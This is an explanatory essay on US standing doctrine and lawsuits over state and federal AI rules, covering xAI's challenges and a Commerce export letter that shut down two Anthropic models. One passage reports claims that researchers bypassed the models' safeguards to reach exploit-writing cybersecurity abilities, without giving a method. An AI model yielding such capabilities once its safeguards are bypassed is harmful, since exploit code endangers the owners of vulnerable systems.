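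That clause mattered when the state repealed the law on 14 May and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). A repeal normally makes a case moot, leaving the court nothing to decide. But the order allows xAI to amend its complaint and requires it to request an injunction within 28 days after the new regulations become final. In October, enforcement was still on hold and the suit was still pending, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). So the promise saved the state from an adverse ruling but gave xAI most of what an injunction would have.

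A defendant has more trouble escaping a suit by changing course once the suit has begun. Courts ask whether the conduct could reasonably be expected to start again. They also hear challenges to restrictions that expire too quickly for anyone to litigate them fully, provided the same plaintiff is likely to face another. In a 2016 case about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short for full litigation. A developer could use this rule if an agency kept issuing restrictions that each lasted a few months.

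### Companies that oppose a restriction

A developer can cite fines, compliance costs, lost sales or compelled speech as its injury. Its remaining difficulty is ripeness, the rule against deciding disputes too early. Under *Abbott Laboratories* (1967), a drug-labelling case, courts consider whether the legal question is ready for a decision and how much the plaintiff would suffer by waiting. A developer can challenge a published audit requirement that will clearly apply to it, even if the audit is not due for some time. Its challenge is less likely to be ripe if officials have yet to decide what the audit must cover.

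A trade association can sue for its members even if it has suffered no injury itself. At least one member must have standing, the subject must be relevant to the association's purpose, and the case must not need the members' individual participation. This can help a developer that dislikes a safety rule but doesn't want to be known for fighting it, although courts often want the association to identify an affected member. Association suits work less well for trade secrets, because the judge would need to know each company's secret.

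A customer who loses access to a model can point to disrupted work and lost money, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued the federal government over a restriction on Anthropic. The customer must also trace the loss to the government, which is simple if an order forced the developer to withdraw the model but harder if the developer withdrew it out of caution. Winning may not restore access, since the developer doesn't have to resume service when an order is lifted. Still, because customers can sue, a government can't keep a restriction out of court merely by persuading the developer not to.

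In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let companies sue over a restriction that affected them only indirectly. The Environmental Protection Agency had allowed California to require carmakers to sell more electric cars and reduce their fleets' average emissions. Fuel producers sued the agency, although the rules did not regulate them. California had estimated that its rules would reduce demand for gasoline by over $1 billion in 2020 and over $10 billion in 2030, but it argued that striking them down would not help the producers because drivers now wanted electric cars anyway.

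Seven justices rejected that argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff needs only a predictable chain of events, which judges may infer from ordinary economics. The producers did not need statements from carmakers about what they would do. Kavanaugh also wondered why California was defending rules that supposedly had no effect.

A cap on the computing power used to train models would predictably reduce sales of chips and cloud services, so after *Diamond* a chipmaker or cloud company could probably challenge it. A duty to publish a safety framework is different because it has no obvious effect on chip sales.

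### People who want stricter rules

An advocacy group can sue over an injury to one of its members or to its own activities. A group worried about catastrophic AI risk has difficulty showing such an injury because its members share the danger with everyone else and nobody knows when it might arrive. Expertise does not solve this problem. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and writer, sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii after two years of trying to work with state legislators on AI regulation, as Hunt explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The judge rejected Hunt's argument that specialist knowledge of AI safety created a personal stake but allowed Hunt to rewrite four of the five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

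Some courts accept an increased risk as an injury. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington, DC, considered an environmental group's challenge to a rule that granted exemptions for an ozone-destroying pesticide. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a 1-in-200,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer. The group had almost 500,000 members, so two or more would probably fall ill, and the court found that the group had standing to sue.

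By the same arithmetic, a claim about AI looks stronger the more extreme the disaster it predicts. Suppose that a missing safety rule adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Each resident's added risk of death is about 1 in 340 million, so the expected number of deaths among 500,000 members is 0.0015, far too low to support standing. If the disaster would kill everyone, each member's added risk is 1 in 10,000, twenty times the skin cancer figure. But a judge would first have to believe the estimate, and the pesticide case rested on well-established science. The same court narrowed this route a year later by requiring both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included.

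Plaintiffs who sue the government for doing nothing face another obstacle. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose it had not approved, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, because the agency has to choose how to use its limited resources. Judges can review the decision if a statute tells the agency when it must act. They can also review an agency's refusal to write a new rule, but they defer heavily to its reasons.

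Causation is also harder to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts. The Court held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Someone who blames a regulator's inaction for a dangerous model would have to show that the developer would have behaved differently if the regulator had acted. Developers already test their models and write safety policies voluntarily, so a judge could easily call the effect of a missing rule speculative.

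### Governments as plaintiffs

A state can sue the federal government over its own losses, such as money it will have to spend or interference with its power to enforce its laws. If a federal agency issued a rule that overrode the New York act, New York could sue over that interference. A state cannot sue the federal government just on behalf of residents who face a danger.

The Court made it somewhat easier for states to sue in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), when Massachusetts challenged the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The state was losing coastal land to rising seas, and five justices thought it deserved "special solicitude". It is unclear how much of that special treatment remains. In 2023 the Court refused to let Texas and Louisiana challenge a federal policy of arresting fewer immigrants, even though the policy cost them money. A state that wanted stricter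 federal AI enforcement would resemble Texas more than Massachusetts, unless Congress had given it a specific right to sue.

A state that obstructs a federal law injures the federal government itself. The government has a harder time suing to protect private companies' constitutional rights. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the government could not sue Philadelphia over police abuse of residents, because Congress had not authorized the suit. In the memo that set up the AI Litigation Task Force, the U.S. Department of Justice told the task force to challenge state laws on several grounds, including that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. If the government sued alone on that ground, a state could question whether the government itself had been injured.

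Joining a developer's case avoids much of this argument, because the developer already has standing and a party that asks for the same relief does not need to prove its own. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, reads the Colorado intervention as a sign that the Justice Department will use private suits in this way. Standing would not guarantee success. In July, a judge appointed by President Trump dismissed a federal suit against Minnesota's immigration policies, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins dismissal of Trump lawsuit* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

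### When the government stops defending a rule

A supporter of a rule can ask to join the defence if it has an interest that the case might damage and that the government may not represent adequately. While the government keeps defending the rule, the supporter usually doesn't need standing. If the government stops, the supporter needs standing to appeal alone.

In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), California's governor and attorney general refused to defend the state's ban on same-sex marriage, so the ban's sponsors defended it at trial and lost. The Supreme Court held that the sponsors could not appeal because they had no more personal stake than other voters, so the trial judge's injunction stood. A state can guard against this by authorizing someone else to defend its laws in court. In 2022 the Court let North Carolina's legislative leaders defend a voter identification law because state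 law gave them that role.

Companies can also have a stake in keeping a rule. Five carmakers that had invested in electric vehicles joined the defence in *Diamond* because they expected rivals to undercut them without the rule. A frontier developer that had already paid for an expensive safety programme could make the same argument. An auditing firm with contracts under the Illinois act could argue that it would lose revenue if a judge blocked the audits. Either would probably have a better claim to appeal than a safety charity.

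None of this helps if the parties agree to a pause, as they did in Colorado. The judge there found that a pause "does not negatively impact nonparties". Those nonparties included the people the law was meant to protect from discrimination, and nobody in the case had a reason to dispute the finding.

### State courts

The constitutional limit on standing in federal courts does not apply to state courts, so each state makes its own rules. California lets taxpayers sue over illegal government spending. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that a mother could sue an amusement park for taking her son's thumbprint without the consent state law required, even if he had suffered no other harm. New York is stricter and generally requires an actual injury.

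Attorneys general don't have to show an injury of their own, because statutes authorize them to sue for the public. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, eight of them sued OpenAI in their own state courts in October 2026 under laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. A company can often move a private plaintiff's case to federal court, but a suit by a state under its own law usually stays in state court.

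California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Anyone could sue under it until 2004, when voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the practice. Advocacy groups can still meet this test more easily than the federal one. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that a medical association satisfied it by diverting staff time to counter an insurer's policy. A year later the US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a dispute over an abortion drug. A safety group that had spent its own resources responding to a developer's conduct might therefore have standing in California state court but not in federal court.

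A group suing under California's Unfair Competition Law would need to identify an unlawful practice. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, which are binding under SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A group could try to use the alleged breach as the unlawful practice, but the developer would answer that the legislature had reserved enforcement to the state.

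### Whether standing favours opponents of safety rules

In her dissent in *Diamond*, Justice Jackson complained that the Court treated plaintiffs "pursuing profits" differently from others. She compared the fuel producers with low-income people who had challenged a New York town's zoning law in the 1970s. The Court had required them to show that specific homes they could afford would be available if they won, but it let the producers rely on common sense about car sales.

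Kavanaugh answered by citing nine recent decisions. They are a fair reply to the charge that the Court favours business, since it had denied standing to conservative states and to doctors opposed to abortion. But the doctors wanted tighter control of a drug and the states wanted more arrests, so both were asking the government to restrict someone else. The decisions therefore do not refute the narrower complaint that standing rules make it easier to challenge regulation than to demand it.

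The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992) that Congress should be able to let citizens sue when officials neglect the law. Scalia had already argued against this in a 1983 article. He wrote that courts exist to protect individuals from the majority, and that someone who wants a law enforced more strictly against others is usually part of the majority and can go to elected officials. If agencies sometimes neglected what Congress had asked for as a result, he thought that was "a good thing, too".

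Supporters of a safety rule that a state has already enacted don't need to sue, because the attorney general defends it at public expense. They are in a much worse position when the responsible officials don't want to act. The current federal administration opposes most state AI regulation, and a group that wanted Washington to restrict a model could rarely get a federal judge to consider the request. Federal lawsuits can therefore easily delay a safety rule but can seldom speed one up.

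Standing doctrine is only part of the reason the public has so little role. California, New York and Illinois could have let residents enforce their frontier AI laws in state court, as Illinois did with its law on thumbprints and other biometric data, but they left penalties to their attorneys general.

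## Developers' suits against state AI laws

Most developers could easily show standing to challenge a state AI law, but xAI filed all three of the best-known suits. It sued California, Colorado and Minnesota between December 2025 and July 2026. The company is now called SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the court papers use the older name.

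| | California | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AB 2013, on training-data summaries | SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI systems | HF 1606, on tools that make fake nude images |
| Date of signing | September 2024 | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| xAI's suit | 29 December 2025 | 9 April 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Time left before the law's start date | 3 days | 82 days | 5 days |
| Trial court | Judge refused an injunction on 4 March 2026 | Judge approved an agreed halt on 27 April 2026 | Judge refused a TRO on 31 July and an injunction on 4 September |
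| Later events | Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November | State replaced the law on 14 May | Eighth Circuit halted enforcement on 2 October |

Colorado and Minnesota both had to stop enforcing their laws, but no court in either case has explained what might be unconstitutional about them. In California, Judge Jesus Bernal examined xAI's constitutional claims in detail and let the law stand.

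### Training data in California

AB 2013 applies to developers of any size that offer a generative AI system to the public in California. They must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they hold, whether they contain personal information and how the developer cleaned them. The duty also covers systems released since January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it under the Unfair Competition Law.

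xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow. The trade-secret claim failed because xAI wrote about the AI industry instead of about itself. It did not show that its own data differed from its rivals' in any way worth protecting. Bernal accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret but, according to Jones Walker, found xAI's account "generalized" and "abstract". A company in this position does face a difficulty, since describing the secret in a public filing would destroy it. But judges often accept such evidence under seal.

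*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also weakened xAI's claim by publishing their summaries without going to court. OpenAI's summary names broad sources such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and xAI has published one that is about as general. If the state accepts documents like these, compliance burdens xAI very little. xAI replies that rivals could learn from even a partial account which data to collect. That could be true of an unusual archive that only xAI had licensed, but California says xAI has not identified any particular secret that it would have to publish.

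AB 2013 covers models that developers released before the legislature passed it, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen xAI's claim. Under *Monsanto*, a company's claim depends partly on how much confidentiality it could reasonably expect when it developed the information, so a developer that trains a model after a disclosure law is enacted would have a weaker argument.

The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI said California was trying to influence its models' output, and quoted a criticism of "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a union body that supported the bill, and does not appear in the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he treated the summaries as commercial speech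 because they help customers choose between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model's training included medical data.

Bernal then had to choose how strictly to examine the law. He was inclined to think the summaries would pass the lenient *Zauderer* test, but the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. Under that test he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win but not a likelihood. He expected the outcome to depend on evidence neither side had yet produced, such as evidence on whether the summaries help customers make important decisions.

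A distinct possibility seems close to the "serious questions" that can support an injunction in the Ninth Circuit. But this lenient test also requires a company to show that it would suffer far more without an injunction than the state would with one, and a company that has already posted a harmless summary would struggle to show that.

The vagueness claim did worse. Bernal agreed that "high-level summary" is not very clear by itself, but pointed out that a list of required topics follows it. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint, despite claiming that the word was unclear. xAI asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but he declined to say because xAI had not claimed to have any. The frontier AI laws also list what a safety framework must cover, so a state could defend them in the same way.

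### The Ninth Circuit appeal

xAI appealed on 17 March, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the law regulates "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges heard the lawyers on 18 November, eight months after the appeal began, and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

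The disclosure duty has applied throughout. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal ends, so the two sides are not building the record that he said might change the result.

xAI has some reason for hope. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the case about social media reports, the Ninth Circuit reversed a judge who had refused an injunction, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recorded. California gave up the disputed provisions in a settlement about five months later, so the interim ruling in effect decided the case.

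The appeal's importance for safety rules depends on the court's reasons. If the judges uphold Bernal's ruling because xAI's evidence was thin, little will change. If they apply strict scrutiny, California would find SB 53 hard to defend. Sokhansanj notes that xAI's arguments for narrowing *Zauderer* would also threaten ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures, which is a reason to doubt that the court will go that far. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind federal courts only in California and eight other western states, and judges in New York and Illinois could disagree with it, so Transformer's suggestion that a broad ruling could upend disclosure laws nationwide is too strong.

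California's supporters seem fairly relaxed about the result. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and the group's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, told Transformer that the courts would probably favour the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group, also took California's side, arguing that courts should review a law leniently if it helps accurate information about a product reach the public.

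### An agreed halt in Colorado

Colorado's law required developers to guard against discrimination by AI systems used for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. xAI challenged it on the constitutional grounds of free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The company mainly objected that it would have to re-engineer its models' answers to fit the state's views.

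The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April and argued only that the law violates equal protection. According to Jenner & Block's summary, the department contends that the law compels developers to discriminate by protected characteristics such as race, and also permits them to discriminate to promote diversity. The first claim assumes that a developer can avoid unequal results only by taking race or sex into account.

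No judge has assessed any of this. Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the halt in a two-page order. Instead of the four injunction factors, he applied those that Colorado's federal court uses to decide whether to pause a lawsuit, which come from a 2006 case involving the business of the band the String Cheese Incident. Because both sides wanted the pause, he needed to find little more than that it would save effort and harm nobody.

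The halt is still broader than most contested injunctions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado barred the attorney general even from opening an investigation, and its order protects every company the law covers, not only xAI. After *CASA*, a federal judge would have had trouble granting a single plaintiff relief that broad if the state had objected.

The halt will probably also last past 1 January 2027, when the replacement law takes effect. If final regulations arrive on 15 December 2026, xAI would have until 12 January to request an injunction. If the judge took as long as Bernal did, a ruling would come around the end of February, and the order would protect companies for another fourteen days after that. Colorado could then never penalize violations from the law's first ten weeks, even if the judge ruled for the state on every point.

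Colorado gave up less by agreeing to a pause than it might seem, because legislators were already reconsidering the law's timing and scope, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), and the attorney general had not finished the regulations. A state with a finished law and a firm start date has less reason to agree to a pause.

### Fake nude images in Minnesota

Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users generate realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photo does not. Legislators passed it by 197 votes to 1. In *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's model, generated about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The office is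 defending the law, so it had an incentive to choose a striking figure, but xAI did not dispute in court that such images do harm.

xAI claimed that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers far too much of it. The claim is a serious one. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the ban is not limited to images made without consent, so it could cover a person who edits a photo of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version but turned against the final law. The state replied that xAI had brought a facial challenge and so had to satisfy *Moody*. In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that xAI had effectively conceded that the law has many constitutional applications.

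The trial court did not resolve that dispute. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank told the two sides to seek an agreement that would preserve the status quo until he could hear the case on a normal schedule, but they failed to reach one. On 31 July he refused a TRO, because a delay of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate" (*X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, D. Minn. 2026). The law took effect the next day.

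After a hearing on 19 August, Frank refused a preliminary injunction for much the same reason. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner, and he found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). xAI therefore did not get the finding of irreparable harm that usually follows from a probable First Amendment violation.

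Frank's emphasis on delay is hard to reconcile with the other two cases. xAI sued 81 days after Minnesota enacted its law, but it waited fifteen months in California and almost two years in Colorado. Bernal based his California decision on the weakness of xAI's claims, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to a halt, so delay hurt xAI most in Minnesota. Techdirt also found it odd to call the harm distant when Minnesota's law allows penalties of $500,000 for each access, download or use, and noted that last-minute suits are common.

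Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, Miller reported on 9 September in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026). xAI then made the same request to the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota. The court granted it on 2 October in a single sentence, without giving reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

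The judges' reasons are unknown. The Eighth Circuit held in 2012 that a plaintiff who shows a likely First Amendment violation has generally met the other requirements for a preliminary injunction, so the judges may have thought the law was probably invalid. They may instead have thought that 81 days was not much of a delay. The difference matters to other legislatures because a state could fix a law that covers too many images but can't control when a company sues. For now, the blocked law gives them no guidance on how to write a better one.

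Minnesota's ban was enforceable for 62 days, and its effect in that time is unclear. xAI had told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's image editing once the law took effect. Two days after that date, Techdirt found no announcement of any change and no sign that the state had sought a penalty.

### Election deepfakes

Delay had been the deciding factor in another Minnesota case earlier in the year, a challenge to a 2023 state law on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people. The law, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent in the last 90 days before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

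Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an injunction against Minnesota's political deepfake ban 16 months after it passed. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant one. Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that the wait undercut the "sense of urgency" such requests usually have, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026) reports that the court agreed Franson had standing, so her request failed only because of its timing. The law had stayed in force through the 2024 election.

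Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos and was Franson's co-plaintiff in Minnesota, had much more success in California. He sued over the state's election deepfake law on 17 September 2024, the day the governor signed it. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law fifteen days later, about a month before the election, and struck it down in August 2025.

These rulings are a weak guide to whether a safety rule is constitutional. Election deepfake laws punish political speech, which receives the strongest protection under American law, while the frontier AI laws regulate what a company publishes about its own product. The rulings are more relevant to timing. A developer that intends to fight a law has good reason to sue on the day the governor signs it, even if it takes effect a year later.

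### The Justice Department's task force

Besides creating the AI Litigation Task Force, the December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's law, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal ones.

After joining the Colorado suit in April, the department filed in support of xAI in Minnesota in August, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The Minnesota filing was surprising because the state defends its ban partly as a protection for children. The executive order had also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but it said that this law should leave state protections for children alone.

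In both cases the department backed a suit that xAI had already started, and it is hard to tell how much difference its support made. Colorado accepted a halt within days of the intervention, but it was rewriting its law anyway. In Minnesota, Frank ruled against xAI about two weeks after the department backed the suit. The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons, so it is unknown whether the federal view influenced it.

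The department would need a different argument against a frontier safety law. Its equal-protection theory depends on a state telling developers to pay attention to race or sex, and the California, New York and Illinois laws don't do that. Unless Congress passed a law overriding the state rules, the department would be left with the interstate commerce claim, which is weak after the pork ruling.

### Why the frontier laws have not been challenged

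No developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026. The lack of a suit is most striking for SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI challenged in December 2025. xAI seems to have prepared to comply with SB 53, since the document that Popular AI links as the company's training-data summary is a frontier AI framework dated 31 December 2025, two days after xAI sued.

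Differences between the laws make this choice sensible. SB 53 protects trade secrets even in the state's own public reports, a protection Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve", and AB 2013 has nothing similar. Large developers were also fairly familiar with what SB 53 required, because they had published safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required them.

Other developers may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide xAI's appeal. They could all use a broad ruling in xAI's favor, and whether xAI wins or loses, they avoid paying for the appeal or being blamed for attacking a safety law.

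Waiting can hurt a developer's case, though. A developer that sued New York in late December, just before the RAISE Act takes effect, would have waited nine months after the governor signed it, more than three times the delay that Frank held against xAI. Judges in New York do not have to follow Frank, but they also count delay against a plaintiff. The Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028, leaves developers more time.

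### How far these cases apply to catastrophic-risk rules

AB 2013 is the closest match to the frontier laws because it also makes developers publish information about their models. CAIDP argues that it serves the same purpose. In its view, removing certain material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done so unless the developer discloses something about its data. The law requires developers to say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets, but a developer can answer with a sentence about removing duplicates, so the short public summary may not give outsiders the information CAIDP wants them to have.

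Bernal's reasoning fits data summaries better than safety frameworks. He called the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare products. A framework about mass-casualty risk mostly informs officials and the public, and few customers will choose a chatbot by reading it. If a court decided that a framework is not commercial speech, it could apply strict scrutiny, as the Ninth Circuit did in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California's best response is that preventing fifty deaths is a much stronger interest than helping shoppers, since strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest.

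The Minnesota ban resembles a release ban more than a disclosure law, because it makes a developer disable part of its product. Its penalties are also far more severe, since a hundred forbidden images could cost a developer $50 million, while a first violation of the RAISE Act costs at most $1 million. The Eighth Circuit's order is therefore some evidence that appeals judges will act quickly against a rule that changes what a product can do and carries ruinous fines, but weak evidence of how they would treat a duty to publish a document.

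In one respect, a state would have a harder time defending a safety rule than Minnesota had. Frank could refer to "undisputed harm" because fake nude images had already hurt people and xAI did not deny it. No AI model has yet caused the kind of disaster that SB 53 describes, and a developer could argue that its models never will. The state would have to rely on estimates of a small probability, which a judge could reasonably find less persuasive than harm that has already happened.

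All three suits also come from the same plaintiff, xAI. It twice filed less than a week before a law's start date, and in California it made general claims where the judge wanted specific ones. Another developer could avoid both mistakes. If several large companies sued New York together soon after it passed a law, with sworn evidence of what compliance would cost each of them, their request would be much stronger than any xAI has made.

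## Lawsuits over federal restrictions on Anthropic

xAI had at least twelve weeks' warning of every state law it challenged. A federal order to a single company can arrive with no warning. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before it exported or transferred either of them, or gave access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day.

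Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company it needs an export licence for specified transactions. Commerce does not publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never written one this broad. The letter counts as a safety rule because the government justified it by the danger of misuse. It came much closer to a release ban than anything in the California, New York or Illinois laws.

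The government had not publicly explained its concern when the first lawsuit was filed. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass safeguards and access the models' full cybersecurity abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If so, officials had reason to act quickly, because a foreign intelligence service could have used the same method.

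Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already public, and it called the order disproportionate, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). No judge ever weighed these two accounts. The shutdown did interrupt safety testing, because Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

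### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

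The regulation concerns a limited set of countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian spy agency. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

Commerce also had to show that giving someone access to a model is an export, a question examined in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal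 the technology.

Commerce had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department does not yet have that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers can laboriously work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends, so it would justify a limit on heavy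 use better than a ban on every foreign user.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they help someone make a controlled item. This theory would avoid the problem, since a user plainly receives the answers. But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help produce.

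### Why Anthropic negotiated

The legal case against the letter looks strong, but Anthropic did not sue. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now provide that model to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not exempt Fable 5.

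When The Next Web asked Anthropic about a customer's lawsuit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. The statement does not explain why Anthropic didn't sue, but there are several likely reasons.

Negotiating was at least as fast as a lawsuit, producing a partial exemption in 14 days. In March, in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic waited 17 days for an injunction, and the judge then delayed her order by a week. A suit against Commerce would also have been harder to win quickly, because export law exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary court review. Winning might not have settled much either, because if a judge held that Lutnick had applied the military-intelligence regulation too broadly, Lutnick could have written a narrower letter the next day.

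Anthropic also had more to lose from a lawsuit, because it would need the government's cooperation for later models and officials were still willing to bargain. It could have claimed that Commerce was retaliating for the Pentagon dispute, as some observers suspected, according to Just Security. But it would then have been accusing the officials it was asking for an exemption.

Negotiating left the government's legal theory untested, so Commerce can use it again, and other developers had reason to notice. Also on 26 June, another AI company released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with the government beforehand. The company described this as a short-term step toward a wider release. It voluntarily accepted a limit much like the one Anthropic had reached after two weeks with its models switched off.

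### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington, DC, on 23 June, eleven days after the first letter. Legion was not part of the negotiations and could not expect an exemption meant for critical infrastructure. The letter directly covered some of its programmers, who are Canadians working in Canada, and this made it easier for Legion to attribute its loss to the government.

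Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that because AI advances so quickly, "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". This is a better argument for irreparable harm than most customers could make. But a judge would probably have asked why Legion could not use another developer's model for a few weeks, and Legion would have needed evidence of the harm switching would cause.

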